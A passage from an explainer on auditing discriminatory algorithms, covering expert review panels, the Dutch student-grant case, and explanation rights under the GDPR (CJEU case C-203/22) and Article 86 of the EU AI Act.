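Officials and judges need more detail, so the auditor should add the gap's uncertainty range (about 27 to 36 percentage points) and mention that "part-time and under two years in the job" describes nearly the same people. If the auditor has run the model with altered ages and found that its decisions change, the auditor should say so in the last paragraph instead of listing possibilities.

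### Giving the findings to a panel

Explaining a difference in treatment clearly doesn't settle whether it is justified. Algorithm Audit, the organisation that examined the Dutch student-finance algorithm, therefore treats the groups found by its clustering program as a starting point and gives the findings to a panel of experts. The panel, rather than the analysts, judges whether the difference is unfair.

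Berendt and Preibusch give an example of the kind of question a panel might face. Mothers may suffer discrimination at work that an analysis of all women would miss, and a search could identify them as a group. The same search might find an equal statistical disadvantage for people with little work experience, which few would regard as unjust discrimination. Because the numbers are the same in both cases, people have to decide whether each disadvantage is unjust.

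For the lender, a useful panel might include a credit specialist, a discrimination lawyer and someone who advises young workers. The panel should see all the competing rules and the applicants each one misses, not only the rule the auditor prefers. Otherwise the auditor could influence the verdict by choosing whether to show the panel a rule about age or one about job tenure.

### What EU law requires

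Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people affected by certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" without waiting for an audit. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice, an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by failing to explain the assessment properly, but another court needed to know what a proper explanation would contain.

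According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the ruling requires the company to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly. The customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations of automated credit* adds that handing over an algorithm is not enough, but that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

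The Dutch student-grant algorithm, to which this ruling may not have applied, shows the difference between an algorithm and an explanation. Its scoring table fits on half a page, but few students could have worked out from it why DUO selected them. DUO could instead have told a 17-year-old at the higher vocational levels who lived 2 to 5 km from their parents: "You scored 94, and we label students with 60 or more as high risk. If you had lived 10 to 20 km from your parents, you would have scored 55. If you had been 30, you would have scored 50."

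The last sentence is useless as advice, because the student can't become 30, but it shows that age affected the result. The student would need to know this to complain of age discrimination. An explanation that mentions only things people can change may leave out the attributes that matter most in law.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies to decisions based on the output of most of the "high-risk" systems listed in the act's Annex III, if the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The GDPR right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, while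 Article 86 can also cover a decision that a case worker bases on a system's output.

It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86. Its original starting date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. An amendment to the act entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones obligations for Annex III systems, which include those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* does not list it among the amendment's changes.

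On paper, the right to an explanation has therefore probably applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that none of its systems will count as high-risk until December 2027. Until a court or the legislator settles this, an applicant refused by a fully automated decision has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

Both rights concern the decision about one person. Neither requires the lender to tell a rejected 23-year-old applicant that it turns down half of all young part-time workers, even though that figure might persuade the applicant to complain.
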